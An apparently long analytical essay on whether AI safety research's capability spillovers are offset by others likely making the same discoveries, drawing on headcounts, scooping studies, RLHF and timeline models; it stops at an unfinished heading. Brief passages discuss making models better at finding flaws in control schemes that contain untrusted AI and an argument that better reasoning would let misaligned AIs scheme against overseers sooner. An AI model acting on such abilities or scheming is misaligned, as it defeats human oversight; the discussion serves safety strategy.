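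The reply also includes reasons to expect little transfer from philosophy in particular. Unlike AI research, questions about what one ought to value don't end in predictions about the world. Companies can also make models creative at AI research more effectively by training them on problems with checkable answers. They can let a model make a huge number of attempts and reward the rare one that succeeds through a clever new idea. In philosophy, nobody can reliably tell that attempt from the confused ones.

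The team's own test results give this some support. As of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many outside tests, but Claude Opus 5 scored higher on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two other companies' models showed the same pattern. So conceptual reasoning seems to be at least partly distinct from general capability.

But scores on the index have also risen roughly linearly since late 2024, as companies released more capable models. General progress evidently improves conceptual reasoning a good deal, though this doesn't show that improving conceptual reasoning contributes to general progress, which a spillover requires. It does affect the benefit, because if ordinary training keeps producing much of the improvement, r_B for the team's work is well above zero. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the ceiling of their main test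 about a year later. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, Oesterheld wants to work on things that companies' default training won't help much, or may even make worse by teaching models to flatter. The rising scores suggest that judging philosophical arguments only partly fits that description.

The critic conceded that a narrow skill like philosophy would probably help alignment and was less likely to help automate AI research. They still disputed whether anyone could improve that skill on its own, but offered to reconsider if shown examples of researchers improving a narrow ability by a method with no wider use. It would help to train a model on the philosophy data and then test whether it has become any better at machine-learning research. This would apply Hendrycks and Mazeika's idea of checking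 general capabilities alongside safety.

Without such tests, it is difficult to say in advance which work will advance capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that laws or voluntary agreements could use to limit the computing power companies spend on capabilities. They thought the boundaries were too fuzzy for any definition to track whether an activity improves capabilities, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than leave out harmful work. A team estimating its own spillovers has good reason to count doubtful cases as capabilities work too.

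### Abilities that no company is training for

The researcher thought the critic had overlooked a more serious danger. Some abilities would help an AI take control from people but have little to do with what companies are trying to train. For example, safety researchers could probably make models much better at finding flaws in control schemes, the monitoring and restrictions that people use to contain an AI they don't trust. Since nobody is working on such abilities directly, a small team might have a large effect on them. In that case r_H is close to zero and the harm counts almost in full.

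The team looks for topics that companies neglect so that its benefits will be counterfactual, but any harm peculiar to those topics will tend to be counterfactual too. If the philosophy dataset in the earlier example also had a harm of 6 that nobody else would have caused, its net value would fall from 4 to −2.

Conceptual reasoning may itself be one of these dangerous abilities. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that the AIs people worry about are already somewhat misaligned, and that it is largely their poor conceptual reasoning that stops them from scheming, or secretly working towards their own goals. On this view, improving that reasoning would bring scheming sooner, and people would get less useful work out of AI before it happened. The team's earlier published case for its work called scheming "a much more important downside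 than the effect on timelines", but the team expected conceptual reasoning to speed up safety more than scheming. williawa expects the opposite. The disagreement depends on how much an AI's better reasoning would help the people trying to make it safe and how much it would help the AI deceive them, so asking who else would have done the work can't settle it.

### Which claim to give up

A defender of the team's work has to maintain that it is tractable, because work that fails has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

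The claim that companies have already made the easy gains is less important, and probably too strong. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, criticises the similar argument that safety researchers can discuss capabilities freely because capabilities researchers have already thought of everything they might say. Some questions are so complex that a new line of thinking can still transform a field, as prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, did in economics. If the overlap is small, a defender can admit that companies have missed some easy gains, count the whole spillover as harm, and still conclude that the work is worthwhile.

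So the defender has to deny that the overlap is large. That denial isn't credible for general techniques, and the team's researcher didn't attempt it. It is plausible for philosophy datasets, although the evidence so far is mostly arguments and a few test scores. Even if the overlap is small, a skill with little use to companies might still help a scheming AI considerably.

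## Who else would make the discovery

Safety researchers who discount their spillovers usually argue that many other people are looking for the same capability gains. AI companies pay very well for methods that make models more useful, so if one person misses such a method, another will soon find it. Far fewer people are paid to study how the method might fail. If that is right, r_H is high and r_B is low, and a researcher can discount the harm more heavily than the benefit without contradiction.

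### Counting both groups

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that have done technical safety research. By its estimate, the 67 still active had the equivalent of about 600 people working on it full-time, twice the estimate for 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The author made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

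Readers thought the total was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people instead of 30. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. From his knowledge of the organisations, Todd is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended).

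The size of the field depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) found roughly 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, where the 2025 analysis had counted only 15 technical safety researchers and 10 people in governance. Hiring can hardly explain a gap that large within months, so the counts probably used very different definitions.

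Nobody seems to have a good count of capabilities researchers. In June 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training, adapting, scaling up or deploying AI systems as of March 2026. For CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to recognise such jobs in postings, then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people held them. Most of these people probably build products with existing methods and would never discover a new way to train a model.

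Company headcounts are also too broad. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), but many of them work in sales. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's job openings and 28% of OpenAI's.

Dividing CSET's half a million by 600 gives more than 800 AI developers for every technical safety researcher, but this compares a broad American workforce with a narrow worldwide one. Olson's figures allow a fairer comparison. If about 30% of the 11,000 employees worked in sales, as the openings suggest, there would be about twenty employees outside sales and safety for each person in safety. Many of those twenty don't do research either, so the ratio of other researchers to safety researchers at these companies is probably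 lower. That ratio may be rising, since the 2025 analysis found that technical safety staff had grown by 21% a year, while one reader estimated 30 to 40% for capabilities. All these figures leave out the AI systems that now do some of the research.

### From headcounts to replacement shares

A simple model turns a headcount into a replacement share. Suppose that everyone looking for a finding makes it at the same small average rate of λ per year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people makes it within t years is then

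r = 1 − e^(−nλt).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that other safety researchers would reproduce the benefit within five years, so that r_B is 0.1. If twenty times as many people are looking for the spillover, the chance that one of them finds it in that time, r_H, is 0.88. For research with a gross benefit of 10 and a gross harm of 12, discounting each by these chances raises the net value from −2 to about +7.5. The model ignores the effect of delays within those five years. It also assumes that the benefit and the spillover are separate findings, so it doesn't apply to a method whose two effects are inseparable, since anyone who rediscovers the method gets both.

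The model's weak point is n, which should count only people working on the question at hand. Someone who designs data centres or cleans training data is unlikely to discover a better way to learn from human ratings. Suppose a company has 2,000 capabilities researchers, five of whom study that question, while ten safety researchers study it elsewhere. The safety researchers are more likely to make the finding next, despite the company's size. RLHF may have been such a case in its early years, if Habryka was right that few capabilities researchers were then working on it.

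People also use the headcount to argue that spillovers from safety research are small in total. Christiano, for example, said that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. This is reasonable as a claim about the average, because if safety researchers make up a twentieth of the field and are no better than others at advancing capabilities, they will contribute about a twentieth of its progress or less. But one finding can matter far more than the average, and people worry about RLHF because they think it did. In the comments on the 2025 analysis, its author compared the roughly 400,000 people who worked on the Apollo programme with the one person who discovered the law of universal gravitation.

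### How often scientists repeat each other's discoveries

The world would probably have had calculus without Isaac Newton, since Gottfried Leibniz invented it independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace also arrived at natural selection independently. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases in which two or more people had made the same discovery. He suspected that even when only one person was credited with a discovery, others had often been working toward it and stopped when that person published.

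Merton's list shows that multiple discovery is common enough to need explaining. But it includes only discoveries made independently by more than one person, so it can't show what fraction of all discoveries are multiple.

Surveys come closer to showing how often scientists are anticipated. In a survey Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two thirds of scientists said that someone had anticipated their work at least once in their careers, and a third were moderately to very concerned that it would happen to their current work. The two-thirds figure covers whole careers, however, and a safety researcher needs to know how likely this is for a single project.

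Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found a way to count duplicates project by project. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing a paper on it. The archive keeps the structure secret, usually for two to six months. If two teams upload the same or a very similar protein before either structure is public, neither can have copied the other's. The archive also includes projects that a team finished but never published.

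Among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5%. In one of them, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded an enzyme structure on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden uploaded nearly the same structure a week later. The Leiden team had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team but published second. Without the Irvine team, the structure would have become available two months later.

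The 5% figure counts only races between teams that had already finished. Scientists typically collect their data a year or two before uploading a structure, so the figure leaves out rivals who were halfway through the work or would have started the following year. The share of structures that somebody else would have solved within five years must be higher, perhaps much higher.

Hagstrom's survey can be reconciled with these results. Hill and Stein put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at about 3% per project. A scientist who faced that risk on thirty projects would have a 60% chance of being scooped at least once. The survey covered other fields and probably used a looser idea of being anticipated, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a scientist can encounter duplication over a career even though any one project is unlikely to have a finished rival.

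Scientists also misjudge the risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they would be to get scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it, and the average answer was 27%, about nine times the actual rate. A safety researcher who feels sure that a company is about to publish the same method may be making the same mistake, and is also tempted to believe it because it excuses the spillover. But most of the losing teams in the study were scooped unexpectedly near the end of their projects, so not knowing of a rival is weak evidence that there isn't one.

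It is hard to say whether duplication is more or less common in AI than in structural biology. A protein has one correct structure, and 91% of the proteins were solved with the same technique, X-ray crystallography, so two teams working on the same protein will produce nearly the same result. AI researchers have more ways to approach a question and are less likely to end up with identical methods. But they don't have to grow crystals, and they can often test an idea in days.

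The most attractive findings may be the easiest to replace. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that proteins with more scientific potential drew more competition, and that teams finished work on them faster and less carefully. If AI researchers behave similarly, a spillover with obvious commercial value will have a high replacement share. But the biologists could judge a protein's potential before starting work. If nobody expects a method to be profitable, its eventual value won't attract competitors in advance.

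### Near-simultaneous discoveries in AI

AI researchers have duplicated each other's work. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling described the variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that can generate new examples resembling its training data. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted much the same method the following month.

Safety researchers have also made similar discoveries within months of each other, despite their small numbers. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features inside language models. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can often tell what each one stands for. About three weeks later, Anthropic published a longer study using the same technique. Between June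 and October 2023, at least three groups published ways to steer a language model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity.

These examples weaken the headcount argument as it applies to benefits. If Cunningham's team had never existed, interpretability researchers would have had sparse autoencoders less than a month later. The safety field is small, but its researchers read the same papers and often pick the same next step. Both teams drew on Anthropic's 2022 work on how models store more concepts than they have neurons, and other researchers had published a preliminary report on the method in December 2022. Because the teams shared so much groundwork, their discoveries were less independent than they might seem, even if neither team knew of the other's work.

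Collecting more such cases can't show how often duplication happens, because people remember pairs of papers that appeared within weeks of each other, and nobody keeps a list of methods that only one group was close to finding. Published pairs can also understate duplication, because a team that sees its idea in someone else's paper may drop the project. About 85% of scooped projects in the protein archive were published anyway, but AI researchers have no comparable archive where they could find the unpublished ones. Measuring a rate for AI safety would require a record of what teams were working on before they published, including the work they abandoned.

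### Ideas that nobody uses

Conjecture objected to the headcount argument, saying that research is not an efficient market. It conceded that something like RLHF might have appeared eventually, but warned researchers not to assume that an idea obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which took a few years to spread.

The history of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is a more extreme case. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest networks could not learn some simple rules, and interest in the field collapsed. Networks with more layers could learn those rules, but researchers had no accepted way to train such networks. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, which requires little more than the chain rule of calculus. It became widely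 known only in 1986, although Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying technique in 1970 and Paul Werbos had described a version in 1974.

Several people made the discovery, but the field still didn't use it for years. A replacement researcher's finding has an effect only if others notice and use it. A safety researcher at a famous company who publishes a neglected idea may therefore be responsible for most of its spillover, even if someone else had already written it down.

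Easy ideas can go unused in this way because research has so many possible next steps that specialists can try only a few. They tend to choose those in directions they already find promising. Researchers may solve a hard problem that everyone considers important before an easy one that nobody has thought of.

Conjecture's February 2023 objection is now weaker for methods that would obviously make models more useful to customers, because competition and commercial pressure have both grown since then. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic alone spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. The objection is about as strong as ever for ideas whose value nobody has recognised, so a researcher who stumbles on one should count most of the spillover.

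### Problems that companies can see

The headcount argument assumes that companies have little reason to produce the safety benefit themselves. In November 2025 Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that they have a strong reason to solve some safety problems. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. They are then unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow one to be deployed, while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well proceed with deployment before it is solved. Dai treats legibility as a matter of degree but discusses the two extremes for simplicity.

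He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative value. Suppose a company won't release a powerful system until it reliably refuses to help with terrorism. The company's own staff would solve this by 2032, but outside safety researchers solve it by 2031. Either way, the system refuses such requests when it is released, so others would have produced the whole benefit, and r_B is 1. But the release comes a year earlier, which leaves a year less to find and solve the problems that the company's leaders can't see, and nobody else would have caused that loss. The harm is therefore less replaceable than the benefit, which is the reverse of what the headcount argument predicts.

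The harm in this example is an earlier release, which can happen even if the research has no capability spillover in the usual sense. Dai compares it to the harm of capabilities research, since both lead people to deploy very powerful AI sooner. One commenter worried instead that solutions to legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

The same commenter distrusted the form of Dai's argument, which was that people shouldn't make a straightforward improvement because somebody else will respond badly. The usual answer to such arguments is that good things are good. Dai replied that capabilities researchers could say the same, since nearly everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and highly capable. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that even a dangerous system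 does damage only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. He had a point, because capabilities researchers could use the same argument as safety researchers to justify ignoring how others will respond.

A more damaging objection is that leaders may deploy systems despite problems they can see. Olson describes AI as a technology that makes errors, is largely untested in real-world use and has had toxic effects on mental health, yet companies sell it to the public. If a company would have released its system in 2031 with or without a solution, the outside researchers did not bring the release forward, and they may have prevented harm. Dai could reply that leaders will be more careful with systems that might kill everyone. Perhaps they will, but a company whose competitors are about to release similar systems will be under great pressure to call a problem solved.

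The safety problem must also be the only thing delaying the release. If the system in the example would not have been capable enough to sell until 2033, solving the problem in 2031 would not bring the release forward. The argument is therefore strongest for the last visible problem delaying a finished system's release, and much weaker for one that researchers solve years in advance.

Work on a legible problem can also lead to work on an illegible one. Dai anticipated this objection and attributed it to Christiano, who had defended RLHF as a way to build the knowledge and skills needed to supervise more capable systems. Dai would ask how much the harder problem depends on the easier one, and whether an even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on. As with RLHF, safety researchers might also learn the same things by waiting for a company to solve the easier problem,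 unless they need the lessons before the company has any reason to start.

### Where others are least likely to step in

One reader saw Dai's argument as an application of the replaceability reasoning that people already used in career advice, and thought Buck Shlegeris had made much the same point in a 2023 talk on choosing research projects. Shlegeris imagines a company close to deploying a transformative AI system and handling the alignment problems as intelligently as it can. He asks what technical research done today would improve its plan. In Dai's terms, the reader said, researchers should look for problems that companies aren't working on yet but will recognise by the time they deploy.

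Asking what a particular replacement would do, and when, is a better test than a headcount. By this test, the replacement share is high for fixes that a company needs before it can sell a product, such as getting a model to follow instructions or stop insulting customers. It is also high for a promising technique that several safety teams have already read about, as it was for sparse autoencoders. In that case the replacement is another safety team, so the technique's authors may be able to claim less of its benefit than they think, even if no company would have developed it.

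The share is lower for work that a company has a reason to avoid. A company that has just launched a model gains little by publishing a careful account of how the model deceives users, and may lose customers. Outside testers can do this work, but the same few have to cover every new model. A company also has little reason to run long studies of how a widely used method fails, because it can usually patch the failures its customers notice.

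Dai favours making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Once leaders understand a problem, their staff have a reason to solve it, so a researcher who explains it well can get a much larger group working on it. Researchers and funders often overlook the same problems as leaders, so few others are likely to explain them. Dai later suggested that the most important illegible problem may be that decision-makers don't realise they shouldn't base decisions only on the problems they can see.

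A low replacement share doesn't make such work valuable by itself. A problem may attract few people because it isn't real, and a problem that is hard to explain is also hard to check. If there is a one in ten chance that the problem exists, a benefit of 10 has an expected value of 1 before any discount for replaceability. A researcher would do as well working on a well-established problem with the same benefit and a replacement share of nine tenths.

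The share can also change during a project. Dai warns that once a problem becomes legible, working on it directly can go from beneficial to harmful if other problems remain hidden, and that researchers should then move on. Most will find this hard, because by the time companies start hiring people to solve a problem, those who spent years drawing attention to it will be its leading experts, with students, funding and reputations that depend on it.

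## Why the same delay can matter more for one effect than for the other

"Others would have found it" usually means they would have found it later. If a safety team publishes a method in January that a company would have published in July, the world has the method from July onwards either way. The team changed only the six months in between and whatever follows from them. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes an early version of this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that probably nobody can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, since public opposition has plausibly stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology.

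A replacement share therefore often depends on how much a delay matters. If r_B is 0.9, having the benefit a few months early is worth a tenth of having it at all. The delay is the same for both effects of a finding, but an early start may be worth more for one than for the other. For example, installing a smoke alarm in January instead of July helps only if there is a fire in those six months, while getting a pay rise in January instead of July brings in extra money in each of them.

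### A model with a deadline

When a team's work makes a finding arrive d months earlier, the safety benefit counts only if the deadline, meaning the moment when somebody deploys dangerous AI, falls within those d months. Otherwise somebody else would have supplied the method in time. The spillover, however, gives companies a useful method d months sooner, so they progress slightly faster and the deadline itself comes sooner. That leaves less time for all other preparation, including other people's safety research.

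Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Let d be 6, and let the deadline be equally likely to fall in any of the next 60 months. If the result is ready in time, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The chance that the deadline falls within the six months is 6/60, so the expected benefit is 0.1 point. Suppose also that the method makes companies progress about 3% faster while nobody else would have had it, which brings the deadline forward by 0.2 months. If each lost month adds 0.3 points of risk, the spillover costs 0.06 points:

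Net value = (6/60 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.1 − 0.06 = +0.04.

If the deadline moves forward by 0.4 months instead of 0.2, the harm doubles to 0.12 and the net value becomes −0.02. The work breaks even if the deadline moves forward by a third of a month, or about ten days. Nobody can predict to within ten days how much a single finding will change when dangerous AI arrives.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence for anyone to be sure when AI will begin to transform the world. A wide range of possible deadlines makes any particular six months less likely to be decisive. If the deadline were equally likely to fall in any of 120 months, the benefit would be only 0.05 points, slightly less than the original loss.

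Changing the length of the delay scales the benefit and the cost equally, so it doesn't change the sign of the net effect. If others would have found the method after three months instead of six, the benefit would be 0.05 and the cost 0.03. So it doesn't help a researcher to argue that a company was very close behind. The researcher has to argue about what people would do with the extra months.

This symmetry disappears if the deadline is more likely to fall in some months than in others. Suppose everyone knows that the deadline is at least two years away. A method that others would find in six months has no direct benefit, and r_B is 1, but the spillover still brings the deadline forward. If the deadline is equally likely to fall in any of the next twelve months, the same method is worth 0.5 points. Getting a safety result early is therefore most valuable shortly before the deadline. A team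 that works many years ahead needs a different justification, usually that its result lets other people start something.

### Soares's argument about serial time

The example took the harm from a lost month as given. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that this harm is very large. He was answering people who say their research advances capabilities but advances alignment more.

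Soares imagines that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year chunks, so 180 researchers working in parallel would finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each. Each step within these chunks depends on the one before, so adding researchers can't shorten them.

Now suppose that human-level AI is 26 years away. A large research programme completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work, but its spillovers bring AI two years closer. The remaining 24 years are too few to finish any of the four long chunks, so the programme has made success impossible despite completing nine tenths of the work. In Soares's view, people who offer two units of alignment progress for one of capabilities are usually giving up serial time to get more divisible labour, even though a shortage of that labour was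 not the bottleneck.

He thinks observing the behaviour of current models is mostly divisible, because many people can do it at once, but that building a theory of how minds work is more serial. He compares the latter to developing general relativity, and suspects a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation that grew up with its flawed concepts and can see past them.

The argument looks stronger than it is because of the numbers chosen. Losing two years would have done no harm if AI were 40 years away, and the long chunks would not have been finished anyway if it were 20 years away. A delay changes the outcome only if AI arrives close to the date when the work would be finished. But nobody knows when AI will arrive, so every lost month has some chance of being the one that prevents the work from being finished. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 30 years from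 now, that chance is 1 in 120, which is still a serious risk if everything depends on finishing.

A more basic objection is that Soares assumes the long chunks exist. Christiano disputed the claim that alignment research is serial while capabilities research is easy to divide, and complained that Soares hadn't really offered evidence for it. The claim is older than Soares's model. People answering the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* traced it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, and pointed to an interview in which Christiano seems to reject it. Soares allows that extra people usually save at least a little time.

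Capabilities research has serial steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens when researchers can't divide the work of technological progress perfectly. Depending on how tight this constraint is, a huge increase in research effort may produce a slower acceleration than expected or no runaway growth at all. If AI development has its own 25-year chunks of serial work, a spillover that only adds to the divisible work hardly brings the deadline closer.

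Soares's argument also supports some safety research that has spillovers. If other researchers can't take the next step until a team has produced its result, producing it six months early gives them six more months of serial time. Soares accepts something like this, and he was much more positive about theoretical work on the foundations of intelligent agents, partly because it seemed more serial to him, even though some of it might advance capabilities. So his model is mainly an argument against divisible research with a large spillover, and gives no reason to discount serial research that nobody else is about to do.

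### How far did RLHF move the deadline?

In a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks. Habryka thought it was closer to eight to sixteen weeks. He believed ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, that much of this would go directly towards human-level AI, and that the release might have started a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

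At 0.3 points per month, Christiano's range for ChatGPT corresponds to about 0.07 to 0.3 points of added risk, and Habryka's to about 0.55 to 1.1. With the illustrative example's benefit of 0.1, only the bottom of Christiano's range would leave the net value positive, but RLHF's real benefit may have been much larger.

These estimates already allow for what others would have done. Christiano urged Habryka to think in terms of "moving how many dollars of investment how far forward in time", since people would sooner or later notice how good language models had become. Discounting a figure like four weeks because ChatGPT was replaceable therefore counts replaceability twice.

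Christiano also estimated the spillovers of safety research in general, in a reply to Conjecture. He multiplied three numbers:

- the share of AI researchers who work on safety, perhaps 1 to 10%;
- how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, compared with someone working on them directly, perhaps 10%;
- how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, perhaps 10 times.

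The product is 1 to 10%, so spillovers cancel that much of the value of safety research. He then lowered his guess to about 1%, because capabilities research is only part of what brings AI closer, along with better chips and experience with products. He also thought that safety research would lose a lot by avoiding every risky topic. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would lose much more than 30% of their output, because they would crowd into the rest.

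By this estimate, the illustrative example, in which spillover cancelled 60% of the benefit, is far too pessimistic about ordinary safety research. Most of the disagreement is about the second number. Christiano said many people in AI safety seemed to put it near 100%, and at ten times that for good alignment work. He agreed that spillovers would be worth thinking about at 100%, and would be a major consideration in choosing projects at ten times that. His estimate is also an average over the whole field, so it can't settle an argument about RLHF, which Habryka considered exceptional.

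### Do small early gains compound?

Conjecture argued that even if others would have developed RLHF eventually, making a little progress slightly earlier can have large effects later, because AI progress is roughly exponential for long periods. Its graph showed two rising curves, one starting slightly ahead of the other. They were far apart by the time they neared the level of a lethal AI, and the higher curve reached that level much sooner.

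Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" increase on the graph was worth a third to a half of all the time remaining. He also thought the argument failed mathematically. On an exponential curve, capability C grows at a rate proportional to its current level:

dC/dt = kC.

A sudden gain that multiplies C by 1 + g brings every later level forward by the same amount of time, ln(1 + g)/k. If capability doubles every twelve months, a 1% gain brings the deadline forward by about five days, whether the deadline is next year or in 2040. The difference in capability between the two curves grows, but the time between them stays the same, and only the time affects the deadline. Shah's rule was to ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. The deadline comes sooner by that amount, with no further adjustment for compounding.

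Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to illustrate the idea, and gave a financial example. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment now, and this grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion in ten years. That works out to about $12 billion. But if all other investment in AI also grows by 20% a year, the $12 billion will be the same share of the total as $2 billion is now. Shah asked why anyone should measure the effect in dollars, and why the discovery would be worth the same amount if somebody made it later.

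One commenter suggested that gains might compound if growth is faster than exponential. In that case, an early 1% gain brings the deadline forward by more than a later one, because the field is slower early on and would have needed longer to make that gain. Shah's rule already allows for this, because a week gained now is still a week at the deadline as long as the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI is.

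Replaceability makes the compounding argument weaker still. Suppose a safety team makes the 1% gain in January and a company would have made it in July. On a simple exponential curve, capability from July onwards is the same either way, so the lead is gone. For the lead to last, the gain must have sped up other progress before July, as the illustrative example assumed. Conjecture described a way this could happen, in which a better technique makes models more impressive and so attracts money and attention sooner. That is a reasonable worry about ChatGPT, but it needs evidence for each finding, which an exponential graph doesn't provide.

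### Does slower progress now mean faster progress later?

Christiano thought nearly the opposite, that if AI looked a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner. Companies would still need time to raise their spending, build products and train staff, and more impressive AI would speed all this up by less than a year. Conversely, if safety researchers hold back a useful method, progress slows now and catches up later, as he had warned when defending RLHF.

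Christiano also valued later time more highly. He thought most safety research in 2023 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done close to a catastrophe, when researchers could study systems that posed the danger. If faster progress takes away a year now but gives back half a year later, and later years are worth twice as much, the loss and gain cancel out. He guessed that faster progress had changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, but that catching up made it less harmful than it seemed.

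Soares thinks this misjudges the value of the later years. When dangerous systems are close, many people may work on alignment, but they will have only a few years. Each view could be right about a different kind of research. Experiments on deceptive models can't be run until models can deceive, while work on a new theory may need to start decades before anyone uses it.

Catching up is rarer than Christiano's argument might suggest. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event halted a technology, its main inputs kept improving, and progress then returned rapidly to the old trend. It reports no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when the war diverted industry. Engineers meanwhile developed the jet engine for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered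 car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, though speeds didn't quite reach the old trend. Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up, but it paused because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, not because of an outside event.

AI Impacts suggested several reasons: governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and students lose interest while it lasts, and makers of the inputs lose a customer. These reasons apply to a pause imposed on a whole industry, but hardly to one safety team that keeps a method to itself. A year's delay to RLHF, for example, would not stop anyone from buying chips. A reader of the AI Impacts post also objected that AI may be unusual because its bottleneck is computing power, which gets cheaper even while researchers pause. Commenters on *Against argument from overhang risk* disagreed about that.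 One pointed out that video games created the original demand for such chips and that people would still need them to run existing models.

Another commenter, who also worked at AI Impacts, had evidence that bore more directly on Christiano's claim. If researchers were merely using up gains in advance, later progress should slow after a large advance, but in preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, it didn't seem to. The dataset was small, and the commenter hadn't analyzed it with rigorous statistics. Still, a researcher who halves the estimated harm of a spillover because the world will catch up is relying on an effect that few other technologies have shown, and even by Christiano's guess, half of the lost time is not recovered.

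### What people do with the extra months

The deadline model left out one of the main reasons for doing safety research early, which is that other people can build on it. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considers several reasons why the timing of work matters. Early researchers can't see clearly which problems will turn out to matter, which favours waiting. But early work can also set the course of a field, help it grow, or complete the first of many steps that have to come in order.

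Suppose the method in the example lets another group begin a two-year project six months sooner, and that project would reduce risk by two points if it finished before the deadline. The head start raises the project's chance of finishing in time by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.2 points to the benefit, for a total of 0.3 instead of 0.1. If the deadline is known to be at least two years away, the head start can still help the project, even though having the method itself early brings no direct benefit.

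Companies can build on early results too. The spillover and everything that followed from it would have to bring the deadline forward by a full month to cancel the larger benefit. This could happen if investors saw an impressive product and paid for much more computing power. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the growth of computing power largely determines how quickly AI systems become able to do longer tasks. But companies can't use the money at once, because a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A better training method doesn't shorten construction, although it may lead a company to start building sooner.

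An early result helps only people who can already use it. Christiano thought that chain-of-thought prompting caught on roughly when models became capable enough to benefit from it, so its early discovery had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. Conjecture disagreed because the technique's results attracted investment. But on the safety side, most of the follow-up work to RLHF also had to wait for better models. Christiano had hoped to build a prototype of a more ambitious alignment method on language models by the end of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic.

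Before it starts, a team can ask whether a delay would hold up the safety work that builds on its method. If another safety group has the staff and models it needs and is waiting only for the method, a six-month delay sets that group back six months. If the follow-up work needs a model that no company will train for two years, the group will begin on the same day whether the method arrives in January or July. But if the method arrives in January, companies may start selling products based on it in February.

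## When AI systems are the replacement

In the cases so far, the replacement was a researcher at a company or in another safety group. By late 2026 it may be an AI system. If a safety team spends half a year developing a training method, AI agents might otherwise have developed it in a week the following year, along with any capability gain it brings. Since the same system can do both safety and capabilities research, a researcher who says that AI would soon have produced the capability gain anyway has to ask whether it would also have produced the safety benefit.

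### DiGiovanni's argument

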